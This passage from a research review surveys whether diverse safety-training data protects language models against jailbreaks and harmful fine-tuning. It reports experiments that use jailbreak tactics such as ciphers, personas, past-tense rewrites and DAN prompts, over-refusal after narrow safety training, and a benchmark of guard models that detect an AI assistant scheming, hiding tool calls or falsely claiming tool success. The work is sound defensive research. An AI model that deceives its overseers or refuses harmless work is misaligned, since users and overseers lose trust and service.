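Activations and gradients, unlike text embeddings, depend on the language model that computes them. LARF chose layer 13 in both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5. Gradient matching was less consistent, even between the two Llama models. On Alpaca, the examples it selected for Llama 3 did more than twice as much damage as random ones, but those it selected for Llama 3.1 did less damage than random ones.

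Examples that He and colleagues selected with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also weakened the safety of other models, including a larger Llama 2 model. This suggests that developers may sometimes be able to reuse a filter's results for a new model, but they would need to test them on that model first.

Gradients also change during training. Once a model is nearly certain to give a refusal, the gradient for that refusal becomes very small, and scaling it to length one can magnify minor differences. Zhang and colleagues recompute the gradient at every step so that it stays current. *Two to Tango* (2026) goes further and selects safety examples whose behavior the model is preserving poorly and that conflict with the new task.

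A diversity score computed once, before training, depends on the similarities between gradients staying roughly the same during training. Huang and colleagues make a related assumption in their theory and cite experiments that support it for short fine-tuning runs, but they leave open whether it holds at industrial scale.

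## Does covering more harm categories, jailbreak tactics and response styles help?

With human labels, a developer can see which harms or attacks a dataset lacks and write examples of them. Researchers have used labels to vary the harm, the jailbreak tactic and the style of the answer in training data. Adding examples of a tactic clearly protects a model against that tactic, but it is much less clear that adding more tactics protects it against ones missing from the training set.

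### How TRIDENT varies harmful prompts

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, built the two datasets from which Li and colleagues later selected prompts by SAE features. They started from the 14 harm categories of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model. A language model without safeguards wrote scenarios for each category, invented people who might appear in them, and then invented acquaintances of those people, which took the data beyond the original 14 categories. The model then wrote a harmful request in each person's voice. This step varies wording and intent together, because a hacker and a politician use different words and want different things. GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe answers. The resulting dataset, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 examples.

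TRIDENT-Edge, with 18,773 examples, adds jailbreak tactics. Wu and colleagues rewrote each request in six ways: a cipher, computer code, translation into a less common language, the past tense, an assumed persona, and ReNeLLM, which combines several changes such as paraphrase and misspelling. They picked one of the six versions at random and used it in place of the original if it got past Llama-3.1-8B's safeguards.

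TRIDENT measures variety of intent by using GPT-4o-mini to sort the prompts in TRIDENT-Core and six other safety datasets into 100 categories. The entropy was 6.21 bits for TRIDENT-Core, equivalent to 74 equally common categories, and 5.08 to 5.56 bits for the other datasets, equivalent to 34 to 47. The 100 categories subdivide the 14 that TRIDENT-Core's pipeline began with, which favours TRIDENT-Core, but its prompts were also the most evenly spread under two other taxonomies.

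### The comparison with six datasets

Wu and colleagues cut every dataset to 3,000 examples and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each. The table gives unweighted average attack success rates, in percent, calculated from their results. Four of the seven tests overlap with the training data. One consists of TRIDENT-Edge prompts, one comes from four of the other datasets, and two use rewriting methods that also appear in TRIDENT-Edge. The last column excludes these four tests.

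| Training data | All seven tests | Three tests without this overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 26.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 31.7 | 19.3 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.6 | 15.0 |
| WildChat | 16.6 | 12.7 |
| AttaQ | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| AART | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| WildJailbreak | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 7.3 | 6.3 |

On the three remaining tests, TRIDENT-Edge led WildJailbreak by only one point, well within the usual noise between training runs. Its lead was larger on other models. On StrongREJECT, one of those three tests, attacks on Gemma-7B succeeded 18 percent of the time after the model was trained on TRIDENT-Edge and 49 percent after it was trained on WildJailbreak. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 8 and 15 percent.

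The datasets were the same size, but their answers came from different sources. Four of the comparison datasets had no answers, so Wu and colleagues generated them with their own method. HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF already had answers, and these two gave the worst results on the three tests. Their answers may explain those results as much as their prompts do.

### Wording and harm categories

Wu and colleagues then tried to vary one dimension at a time. They made two versions of TRIDENT-Core with less varied wording, one by having a model rewrite the requests in simpler words and the other by picking requests that resembled one another. After training on 3,000 examples from either version, attacks succeeded about 19 percent of the time on average, compared with 12 percent after training on an ordinary sample of 3,000. Requests that share many words often share a subject too, so picking similar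 ones probably also narrowed the range of harms. Rewriting is the better control because it was meant to preserve each request's intent, though the simpler requests may also be shorter or vaguer.

For intent, they trained one model on violent and non-violent crimes only and another on all 14 categories, using prompts of 20 to 50 tokens for both. The narrow model did somewhat better on its own two categories and worse on the other twelve. Training on examples of a harm therefore helps with that harm. But the broad set contained every category in the test, so the experiment can't show whether variety helps with a harm that neither set covers.

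A model trained on a single topic can even appear to resist all harms. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals of requests for political persuasion and propaganda. The average unsafe rate fell from 26.3 to 0.1 percent on three general safety benchmarks, which cover many harms unrelated to politics. But refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2 to 74 percent, so the model had largely learned to refuse requests whether or not they were harmful. Wu and colleagues found that general helpfulness improved, but that measure doesn't test for over-refusal.

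### One tactic against six

The tactic experiment in *TRIDENT* used the same requests in three forms: all in the past tense, all rewritten with ReNeLLM, and in the mixed forms of TRIDENT-Edge. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Before training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| XSTest, in the past tense | 41 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
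| AdvBench, with a persona | 44 | 49 | 36 | 9 |
| SC-Safety, in Chinese | 35 | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| StrongREJECT | 25 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| DAN | 49 | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| JailBreakV | 45 | 28 | 24 | 19 |

The gap is widest on persona prompts, but only the mixed training set included them, so the single-method models were tested on a tactic they hadn't seen. The past-tense test is more surprising. Attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time against the model trained only on past-tense requests, but 3 percent of the time against the model trained on the mixed set, where only some requests were in the past tense.

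None of the three training sets drew on the jailbreak collections DAN and JailBreakV. The mixed set's lead over ReNeLLM shrinks to 6 points on DAN and 5 on JailBreakV, about the smallest gap that can be distinguished from noise when comparing two single training runs. The tactics also aren't wholly new to the mixed model, since DAN prompts typically tell the model to play a character without rules, which resembles the persona method.

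Wu and colleagues don't state the sizes of the three sets. The mixed model is probably the 3,000-example model from the main comparison, because their results match on all five tests that the two experiments share. The sizes of the other two sets are unknown.

The prompts also differed in strength. For TRIDENT-Edge, Wu and colleagues favoured rewritten prompts that had already succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, and they describe no such filter for the single-method sets. In a separate experiment, they used the prompts to attack Llama-3-8B. Each of the six methods alone succeeded 27 to 42 percent of the time, so an unfiltered mixture in equal parts would succeed about 34 percent of the time, the average of the six rates. TRIDENT-Edge succeeded 81 percent of the time. Mixing can't explain that gap, so the filter probably does. A model may learn more from attacks that work than from attacks it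 would have refused anyway, regardless of how varied the attacks are.

The two single-method sets make a fairer comparison, because neither seems to have had the filter. ReNeLLM combines several kinds of change, and the model trained on it did better than the past-tense model on five of the seven tests. This is weak evidence that variety helps, since the two methods can differ in many other ways.

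### Egida and attacks absent from training

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, kept the tested topics and attack styles out of every training set. They built their dataset, Egida, by gathering 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, labelling the topics by hand, and combining the requests with 20 attack styles. Egida also supplied jailbreak examples to the pool in the DOG-DPO experiment.

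| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Topics** | Violent crime, cybercrime, sexual crimes and erotica, hate and harassment, fake news, dangerous acts and self-harm | Illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, health |
| **Attack styles** | Eleven, including past tense, technical reports, and ReNeLLM with Python or LaTeX | Nine: DAN, seven variants of FuzzLLM, and ReNeLLM with a teacher |

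The separation isn't perfect, since different versions of ReNeLLM appear on both sides, but it is stricter than the one in *TRIDENT*.

The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion. Each training pair combined a safe answer from another model with an unsafe answer from the model being trained. Every training set, regardless of how many attack styles it contained, therefore included only prompts that had already drawn an unsafe answer from that model. The tactic experiment in *TRIDENT* lacked this shared filter.

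Training on all the available pairs cut attack success on unseen topics and styles by 10 to 30 points. For three of the models, most of this reduction came from the first 2,000 pairs, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving roughly in line with the amount of data. Attack success varied little between unseen topics but much more between unseen styles. The most effective attack styles also differed between models, even within a family, so a list of dangerous styles made for one model may not apply to another.

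Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of topics from one to six and the number of attack styles from one to twelve, and repeated this with different amounts of data. More variety lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly overall. The number of examples mattered more. They conclude that variety helps but is not fundamental.

This is consistent with the steering experiment by Chen and colleagues, which suggested that attacks share a component a model can learn from a single family of attacks. If so, training on attack styles beyond the first adds little protection against styles missing from the training data. It would still help a great deal when the test includes the added styles, as the persona test in *TRIDENT* did.

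The result may not carry over to models without earlier safety training. All four models had already had it, so a narrow set may have been enough to strengthen behavior they had already learned. Training on more examples can also make models refuse more harmless prompts. After training on close to 4,000 pairs, Llama 70B refused over 20 percent of the harmless prompts on both parts of OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. With 50,000 pairs, made by adding other datasets, Llama 8B refused up to 35 percent of the ordinary prompts and 70 percent of a harder subset.

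### Filling a grid of harms and tactics

*DACE* rewards an attacking model for finding attacks in categories it has neglected, while a second model learns to resist these attacks. This replaces collecting labelled attacks beforehand. The categories form a grid of 12 harms by 10 attack styles, or 120 cells. Late in training, the attacker's prompts covered 88 percent of the cells, compared with 46 percent for MAGIC, an earlier method of the same kind.

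Coverage exaggerates this difference because it counts a cell with one attack the same as a cell with a thousand. The two sets of attacks were nearly equal in entropy, equivalent to about 32 evenly used cells for *DACE* and 29 for MAGIC. The stored pool of successful attacks, on which the defending model also trains, was spread far more evenly, equivalent to 74 cells.

Averaged over six tests, attacks succeeded 4 to 11 points less often against the *DACE* defender than against MAGIC's, depending on the model. This difference can't all be credited to coverage, because the main comparison introduces the coverage reward and the stored pool together, and the pool also makes the defender practise on old attacks it would otherwise forget.

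The grid describes single prompts, so it does not cover attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. When each harmful goal got ten multi-turn attempts, at least one succeeded against the defender for 79 percent of the goals, compared with 85 percent for MAGIC and 95 percent for the original model. Some protection therefore extended beyond the listed tactics, but the defender remained easy to break with repeated multi-turn attempts.

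### The same prompts with more varied answers

The four safety datasets of Huang and colleagues, among which more varied answers went with safer models, all used the prompts of HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests:

- **Fixed refusal:** one sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," for every prompt.
- **Ten refusals:** a random choice from ten similar sentences.
- **Ordinary answers:** safe responses that Qwen3-8B wrote for each prompt.
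- **Ten styles:** the same model's rewrites of those responses in styles such as witty, poetic and technical.

They expected narrow answers to make safety easier to undo. In a simplified version of their theory, which treats an answer as a single choice and different answers as unrelated, the pull away from safe behaviour grows with

$$\pi^+\sum_i p_i^2$$

where $\pi^+$ is the model's probability of answering safely and $p_i$ is the share of its safe answers that take form $i$. If the model always uses the same refusal, the sum is 1. If it uses ten refusals equally often, the sum is $10\times0.1^2=0.1$. The real difference is likely to be smaller, because the ten refusals in the experiment share many of their words.

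Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each dataset with three random seeds. They then trained the models further on either unsafe answers or the harmless Alpaca instructions. In both cases, models that had learned from narrower answers lost safety faster than equally safe models that had learned from more varied ones. Matching the models by safety level matters because those trained on varied answers started out safer.

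The datasets differed in more than variety. The ordinary answers probably contain more explanation than the stock refusals, and Kim and Kim's experiment on over-refusal showed that explanations can have an effect by themselves. Comparing one refusal with ten, or ordinary answers with their restyled versions, comes closer to changing variety alone. The safety test used the same HEx-PHI prompts as the training, so the experiment provides no evidence about new harms or jailbreaks.

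The four datasets contain identical prompts, so any diversity score computed from the prompts alone, whether with embeddings, activations or labels, would be the same for all four. Most of the scores considered so far have this limitation. Embeddings of the answers or gradients could capture the differences between the answers.

### When varied answers make safety worse

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect when the variety came from mixing several models' answers. They built preference pairs for DPO in several ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts. In the single-source version, the model being trained wrote all the answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Other versions used answers from a pool of six or eleven models, or paired an answer from GPT-4o or another stronger model with one of the trained model's own.

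Training on the model's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate across the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The mixed pools did worse, and direct pairing with a stronger model's answers did worst. Each rate comes from only 100 answers to AdvBench prompts, so small gaps between methods are unreliable, but the order was consistent. The methods scored about the same on general benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how easily a model can tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, probably because the model had learned to recognize GPT-4o's style rather than what makes an answer safe. This problem arises when training contrasts two answers. Huang and colleagues trained only on safe answers, which were either template sentences or written by one model, so their results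 don't conflict with those of Wang and colleagues.

It may also help explain why variety mattered so little in Egida. Egida paired another model's safe answer with the trained model's own unsafe one, much like the pairing that worked worst for Wang and colleagues. If the models partly learned to prefer a style of answer, the range of topics and attacks in the prompts would have mattered less. Nobody has tested this by repeating the Egida experiment with the model's own safe answers.

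### What a list of categories leaves out

The main strength of labels is that they show what is missing. Under one taxonomy, 86 percent of the prompts in AART concerned violence and about 1 percent concerned self-harm. A developer can tell from those figures to write more prompts about self-harm, but could not tell from a low Vendi score which topics to add.

But a list of harm categories can't show that a dataset is missing harms the list leaves out. As López-Ávila and colleagues point out, Llama Guard 3's elections category covers false information about how voting works but not targeted political manipulation. A dataset could therefore cover all 14 categories without a single example of such manipulation. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which samples safety examples partly by harm category during later fine-tuning, also relies on a fixed taxonomy and proposes finer or adaptive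 categories as future work.

Topic labels also don't distinguish requests a model should refuse from requests it should answer. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of political prompts that share a subject but differ in intent. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to training would not have raised a count of topics, but it cut refusals of new harmless prompts of this kind from 33 to 4 percent, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 92 to 88 percent.

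Treating all categories as equally different also makes a score depend on how finely the list is divided. *TRIDENT* has 100 categories and lists sextortion separately from sextortion of minors, and fraud separately from medical fraud. Splitting a category this way raises a dataset's entropy without adding any prompts. A measure that accounts for how similar categories are, as the Vendi score can, would reduce the problem, but someone would have to decide how similar each pair is.

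Some lists mix kinds of harm with means of causing it. For instance, Llama Guard's category for code interpreter abuse describes a tool that someone could use for several kinds of harm. The grid in *DACE* separates harms from means, but it assigns each attack exactly one style, so a prompt that combines role-play with a cipher doesn't fit properly. Attacks with different labels also may not affect a model differently, because some attack families overlap in activation space.

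Of the labelled dimensions, jailbreak tactics have the best evidence, provided the labels are used as a checklist of tactics to cover. In Egida, attack success varied more between jailbreak styles than between topics, so omitting a tactic is likely to weaken safety more than omitting a topic. In the steering experiment, adding a known tactic brought large gains against that tactic. The evidence for varied answers comes from a cleaner experiment, but it tested only familiar prompts. Egida is the most direct test of whether a longer list of tactics helps against unlisted ones, and it found no significant difference.

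## Does diverse safety data protect a model through later fine-tuning?

Robustness can also mean staying safe through further training. Developers often fine-tune chat models for new tasks, and even harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so researchers build filters for damaging examples. In a harmful fine-tuning attack, someone deliberately mixes harmful requests and compliant answers into the fine-tuning data.

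Developers can choose the original safety data so that its effects last through later fine-tuning, or they can mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. In both cases, the question is which examples protect the model best, and whether a varied set protects it better than a random one.

### Refusals and harm categories

*How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, examines two properties of the safety examples that developers mix into fine-tuning data: whether the answer refuses a harmful request, and whether the examples cover harm categories evenly. Pham and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples drawn from the 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues had made. A language model labelled the harm categories, and a classifier separated refusals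 of harmful requests from other safe answers.

The table gives attack success rates in percent on jailbreak prompts from SALAD-Bench. The figures are averages over repeated draws.

| Safety examples | Random | Balanced categories | Balanced categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
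| 350 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Balancing the categories lowered attack success by 1.3 points on average, and using only refusals lowered it by another 2.0. If the reported margins are 95 percent intervals, the effect of balance alone exceeds the noise only at 150 examples, while the combined effect exceeds it at 50, 100 and 150. Adding more random examples had a far larger effect than either.

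The comparison lacks a set of randomly chosen refusals, so it can't show whether balance still helps when every example is a refusal. In two side experiments, Pham and colleagues found that randomly chosen refusals worked better than other kinds of safe answers, but neither experiment included a balanced set.

They also tried choosing the most typical examples of each category, those closest to the category's centre in text embeddings. These sets beat random ones at 50 to 150 examples but did slightly worse from 250 upward. This may be because typical examples become redundant as a set grows. Each result comes from a single set, however.

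The main experiment is also an imperfect test of whether safety tuning survives later fine-tuning, because it appears to use the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety tuning to lose. The researchers repeated the comparison on four other models, including chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Balanced refusals gave harmfulness scores 3 to 17 percent lower than random examples did in all eight comparisons, but the researchers did not test balance alone on these models.

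### Filling a model's own gaps

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested balanced refusals again on three chat models. Each model was fine-tuned on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, programming and translation, with one safety example for every hundred task examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the tasks and three safety benchmarks.

| Safety data and model | None added | Random | Balanced refusals | DataRx |
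|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 27.9 | 13.7 |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| BeaverTails, Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 71.7 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 13.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Aegis, Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 37.8 | 32.9 | 30.0 |

All three models were less safe with random examples from BeaverTails than with no added safety data, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise in that dataset. Balanced refusals beat random examples in every comparison. But the filter for refusals probably removes many of the bad examples, so these results don't show how much balancing helps either.

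DataRx, the paper's own method, looks for requests that the model currently handles badly. The model answers each harmful request, and DataRx scores how much more closely the answer's hidden states resemble those of known refusals than those of known unsafe answers. It scores the dataset's safe answer the same way, then selects the examples with the largest difference between the two scores.

This rule has no diversity term, yet it beat category balance in all six rows. Knowing what an existing model gets wrong seems more useful for protecting it than covering a list of harms evenly. But when the researchers varied the amount of safety data on a mathematics task, safer models generally also refused more harmless requests.

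*GR-SAP* (2026) uses difficulty less strictly. It mixes in equal numbers of difficult and easy safety examples where possible, because a random draw would contain few difficult ones.

### SPARD and determinantal point processes

*SPARD* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) selects safety examples for both relevance and diversity. It uses a determinantal point process (DPP), which gives each possible set of examples a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two examples with similarity $k$, the determinant is $1-k^2$, and any set that contains an exact duplicate has a determinant of zero, so it is never selected. DOG-DPO uses the same kind of determinant.

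An ordinary DPP ignores relevance, so Chen and colleagues give each safety example a relevance score $q$, which is its cosine similarity to the nearest example in the fine-tuning data. At their chosen setting, the determinant for two examples becomes

$$(q_1q_2)^{8}\,(1-k^2)$$

Most of the relevance scores were above 0.9, so the method uses a high exponent to magnify the small differences between them. Suppose the method has already chosen an example with relevance 0.95 and is considering three others.

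| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the chosen example | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.043 |
| Different, almost as relevant | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.214 |
| Different, much less relevant | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.029 |

The method picks the second candidate. It would still rank the near copy above the third, so diversity can't fully make up for low relevance. Like DOG-DPO, the method builds the set one example at a time.

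The vectors that the paper calls embeddings are activations. Each is an average of the final-layer hidden states of the model that the researchers are about to fine-tune, so the experiment doesn't test diversity in the output of a separate text encoder.

SPARD also changes the training itself. After each update on the new task, it checks the model's loss on a safety example. If the loss is above a threshold, a correction called a safety projection moves the parameters along the safety gradient to lower the loss, with a limit on the step size.

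### How much of SPARD's gain comes from selection?

In the main experiments, the fine-tuning data included harmful examples equal to 10 percent of the task data. Safety examples made up only 3 percent of the fine-tuning data. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over four sources of harmful examples.

| Method | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Llama 3B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, science questions |
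|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0 | 30.6 | 19.0 |
| No protection | 87.9 | 91.4 | 40.3 |
| PTST | 74.6 | 79.5 | 30.3 |
| Random safety examples | 73.6 | 82.0 | 41.7 |
| SafeGrad | 30.2 | 71.8 | 20.6 |
| Lisa | 19.1 | 24.2 | 18.8 |
| SPARD | 9.5 | 12.1 | 14.5 |

PTST adds a safety prompt when people use the finished model. SafeGrad removes the part of each task update that conflicts with safety, and Lisa alternates between task and safety data while limiting how far the model drifts. SPARD had the lowest average in all three settings. On Qwen, it also kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics, with an accuracy of 85.8 percent, compared with 86.8 percent without protection and 78.5 percent with Lisa.

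These results can't show whether diverse selection helped, because SPARD differs from random mixing in both its selection and its training method. Chen and colleagues separated these effects by testing several selection rules on Qwen, with and without the projection.

| Safety examples | Ordinary mixing | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.6 | 15.9 |
| Least similar to the fine-tuning data | 82.1 | 58.8 |
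| Most similar to the fine-tuning data | 74.6 | 16.5 |
| Relevant and diverse (DPP) | 74.9 | 9.5 |

SPARD beat ordinary random mixing by 64 points. The projection with randomly chosen examples accounted for 58 of those points, and choosing the examples with the DPP added the other 6. Without the projection, the DPP did no better than random choice.

With the projection, the DPP's advantage is probably real. It had the lowest attack success rate against each of the four sources of harmful data, and each average covers four training runs. If the runs were as noisy as Chang and colleagues' runs, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Diversity seems to be part of the reason, since choosing only the most similar examples worked no better than choosing at random. In a separate test, giving relevance much less or much more weight also weakened the defence.

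However, SPARD's harmful training examples, safety examples and test prompts all came from the same four datasets. Its diversity therefore helped the model handle known kinds of harm after an attack, but this doesn't show that it protects against new ones. The paper measures accuracy on the new tasks but not how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Safety data that differs from the later task

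Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, studied whether safety lasts longer when the original safety data is unlike the later fine-tuning data. *Pharmacist* (2025) also selects from the original safety data, but trains a selector to rank examples by their quality and importance for safety.

Hsiung and colleagues started with base models and trained them on 52,000 general conversations plus safety examples. The safety pool had 7,774 harmful prompts with safe answers from a Llama 2 chat model. They ranked these examples by the average cosine similarity between their activations and those of the later task's data, then made three kinds of set:

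- **High similarity:** the 1,000 or 5,000 examples most like the later task.
- **Low similarity:** the same number of examples least like it.
- **Random:** the same number drawn at random.

They then fine-tuned each model on one of four datasets without adding safety examples. Alpaca and SAMSum, a collection of chat messages with summaries, were harmless. They chose the other two to damage safety. One had 100 list-style Alpaca examples, and the other had 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives unsafe rates in percent for Llama 2 13B with 5,000 safety examples and, for comparison, with the full pool.

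| Later training | High similarity | Random | Low similarity | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| List examples | 70.3 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Harmful examples | 80.7 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 73.3 |
| Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

The low-similarity sets gave a lower unsafe rate than random sets in 34 of 36 comparisons across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and tied in one. Most of the gaps are small for a test of about 300 prompts, but so many results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance.

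The comparison with high-similarity sets overstates how much similarity affects durability. After the later training, models trained on those sets were on average 5.8 points less safe than models trained on low-similarity sets, but they were already 3.9 points less safe before it. The comparison with random sets is better evidence, because the advantage of low similarity was only 0.9 points before the later training and grew to 4.0 points after it.

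A developer may still do better by keeping all the safety data. The full set gave a lower unsafe rate than the 5,000 least similar examples in 11 of 20 comparisons, including eight of the ten in which the later fine-tuning task was harmless.

### Dissimilarity is not diversity

A safety set can be very different from a later task without being varied itself. Suppose the task's activation vector points east. Two safety examples that both point north have a cosine similarity of 0 with the task and 1 with each other. If one pointed south instead, both would still have a similarity of 0 with the task, but their similarity to each other would be -1, the lowest possible. Hsiung and colleagues selected safety data for its distance from the task, so their results don't show whether variety within the safety set helps.

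To examine variety within the later training data, they grouped Alpaca's examples into 20 clusters by activation and fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 100 examples from a cluster of list-style requests. The model's unsafe rate reached 56.3 percent, compared with 40.7 percent after fine-tuning on the 100 examples that He and colleagues' method ranked most harmful. A cluster from Dolly gave a similar result. Narrow task data may therefore be especially damaging, but the chosen clusters also had distinctive formats, such as lists and classification questions, which could explain some of the harm.

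### Should safety data resemble the later task?

SPARD favours safety examples that resemble the fine-tuning data, while Hsiung and colleagues recommend examples that don't. The difference in when the model is trained on these examples probably explains most of the apparent conflict.

When safety training comes first, its effects have to survive later fine-tuning without reinforcement. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when the safety data resembles the fine-tuning data, both activate the same internal pathways, so fine-tuning overwrites what the model learned about safety. If safety examples are mixed into the fine-tuning data, the same overlap could help, because examples that share pathways with the new task could correct the damage as it happens.

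The projection can't be the whole explanation, because similar safety examples also beat dissimilar ones under ordinary mixing, by 74.6 to 82.1 percent. The two papers also measure similarity differently, but this doesn't fully explain the conflict either. SPARD uses the nearest fine-tuning example, which for a harmful request is likely to be one of the attacker's examples rather than a mathematics problem, while Hsiung and colleagues average over the whole task. Yet when their later fine-tuning data consisted only of harmful examples, low similarity still gave a lower unsafe rate than high similarity in eight of nine comparisons.

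Neither paper varies only the stage at which safety data is added. A direct test would use one model and one pool of safety examples, and compare adding the similar and dissimilar sets before later fine-tuning with adding them during it. Including a varied and a narrow set at each level of similarity would also show whether diversity helps at both stages.

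## When does diverse selection do no better than random sampling?

Without SPARD's projection, diverse selection did no better than random selection, and other safety experiments have had similar results. In Egida, adding attack styles to the training data gave no significant protection against the styles left out. When Li and colleagues selected prompts by SAE features, even the set with the lowest coverage did about as well on average as a random one. These results could mean that variety matters little for safety, or only that the random sets already had enough of it.

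### Seven kinds of failure absent from training

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more varied training helps guard models recognize new kinds of failure. Existing guard models are hard to test this way because their developers trained them on so much safety data that few failures are new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF and responses of varying harmfulness written by a language model.

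Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has seven kinds of failure that the restricted set leaves out. Two involve misusing software tools. In one, an AI assistant claims success for a function call that failed or never existed. In the other, it makes a call nobody requested, such as emailing out the user's data, and hides it. The remaining five are jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme sycophancy, subtle attempts to control the user, and scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden malicious aim.

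The measure is recall, the share of unsafe conversations that a guard flags when its threshold is set to flag 1 percent of familiar safe conversations. A guard based on Gemma 2 9B flagged 90.8 percent of familiar unsafe conversations, but an average of 31 percent across the seven new kinds.

### One varied guard against six narrow ones

For each kind of failure, Feng and colleagues compared two ways of training on the other six. One was to train a single guard on the restricted set plus all six. The other was to train six guards, each on the restricted set plus one of the six kinds, and count a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. They call the second result the union. For failure type $i$, it is

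$$P_{x\sim D_i}\big(\exists\, j\neq i:\ S^j(x)>t^j\big)$$

where $D_i$ is the set of conversations with that failure, $S^j(x)$ is the score from the guard trained with type $j$, and $t^j$ is that guard's threshold.

The union is the right control because a varied training set is also more likely to contain something close to the test. Training the Gemma 2 9B guard on all six other kinds raised its recall on false claims about tools from 0.6 to 30.7 percent, but adding hidden tool calls alone raised it to 28.4 percent. The two tool failures resemble each other, so nearly all of the gain came from relevance rather than variety. The union benefits from this resemblance too, but only the single guard can also learn from the combination.

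The table gives recall in percent, averaged over six models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The last column shows the number of models for which the varied guard beat the union.

| Failure left out | No added data | Union of six guards | One varied guard | Varied guard better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 29 | 59 | 76 | 6 of 6 |
| Hidden tool calls | 1 | 13 | 21 | 4 of 6 |
| Insecure code | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 of 6 |
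| Sycophancy | 46 | 56 | 53 | 2 of 6 |
| False claims about tools | 0 | 21 | 16 | 2 of 6 |
| Jailbreaks | 32 | 52 | 47 | 1 of 6 |
| Controlling the user | 77 | 87 | 79 | 0 of 6 |

On average across all seven kinds, the varied guard caught 42 percent and the union 41 percent. The clear exception is scheming. With Gemma 2 9B, the varied guard caught 82 percent of the scheming conversations and the union 58 percent, so at least 23 percent of them were caught by the varied guard but by none of the six narrow guards.

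For some models, the added variety did not help or even lowered recall. The smallest Gemma guard caught 72 percent of the controlling conversations with no added data and 69 percent after training on the six other kinds. The largest caught 49 percent of jailbreaks after training on the other six kinds, about the same as with no added data, whereas adding only insecure code raised its recall to 56 percent. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with certain failures, but not reliably.

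The comparison favours the union in one respect, because each of the six guards has its own 1 percent allowance for false alarms, so together they could flag up to 6 percent of safe conversations. Raising the allowance from 1 to 2 percent, with no added data, increased the Gemma 2 9B guard's average recall by about five points. If the six guards had stricter thresholds, some of the varied guard's losses would probably shrink or disappear. The comparison also favours the varied guard in that it trained on more added examples than any of the six, so its gains may come partly from quantity.

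MOOD shows that training on varied failures doesn't reliably help with new ones. It compares named kinds of failure and has no randomly selected training set, so it doesn't show whether selecting data by embeddings, activations or gradients would beat random sampling.

### Five hundred random examples

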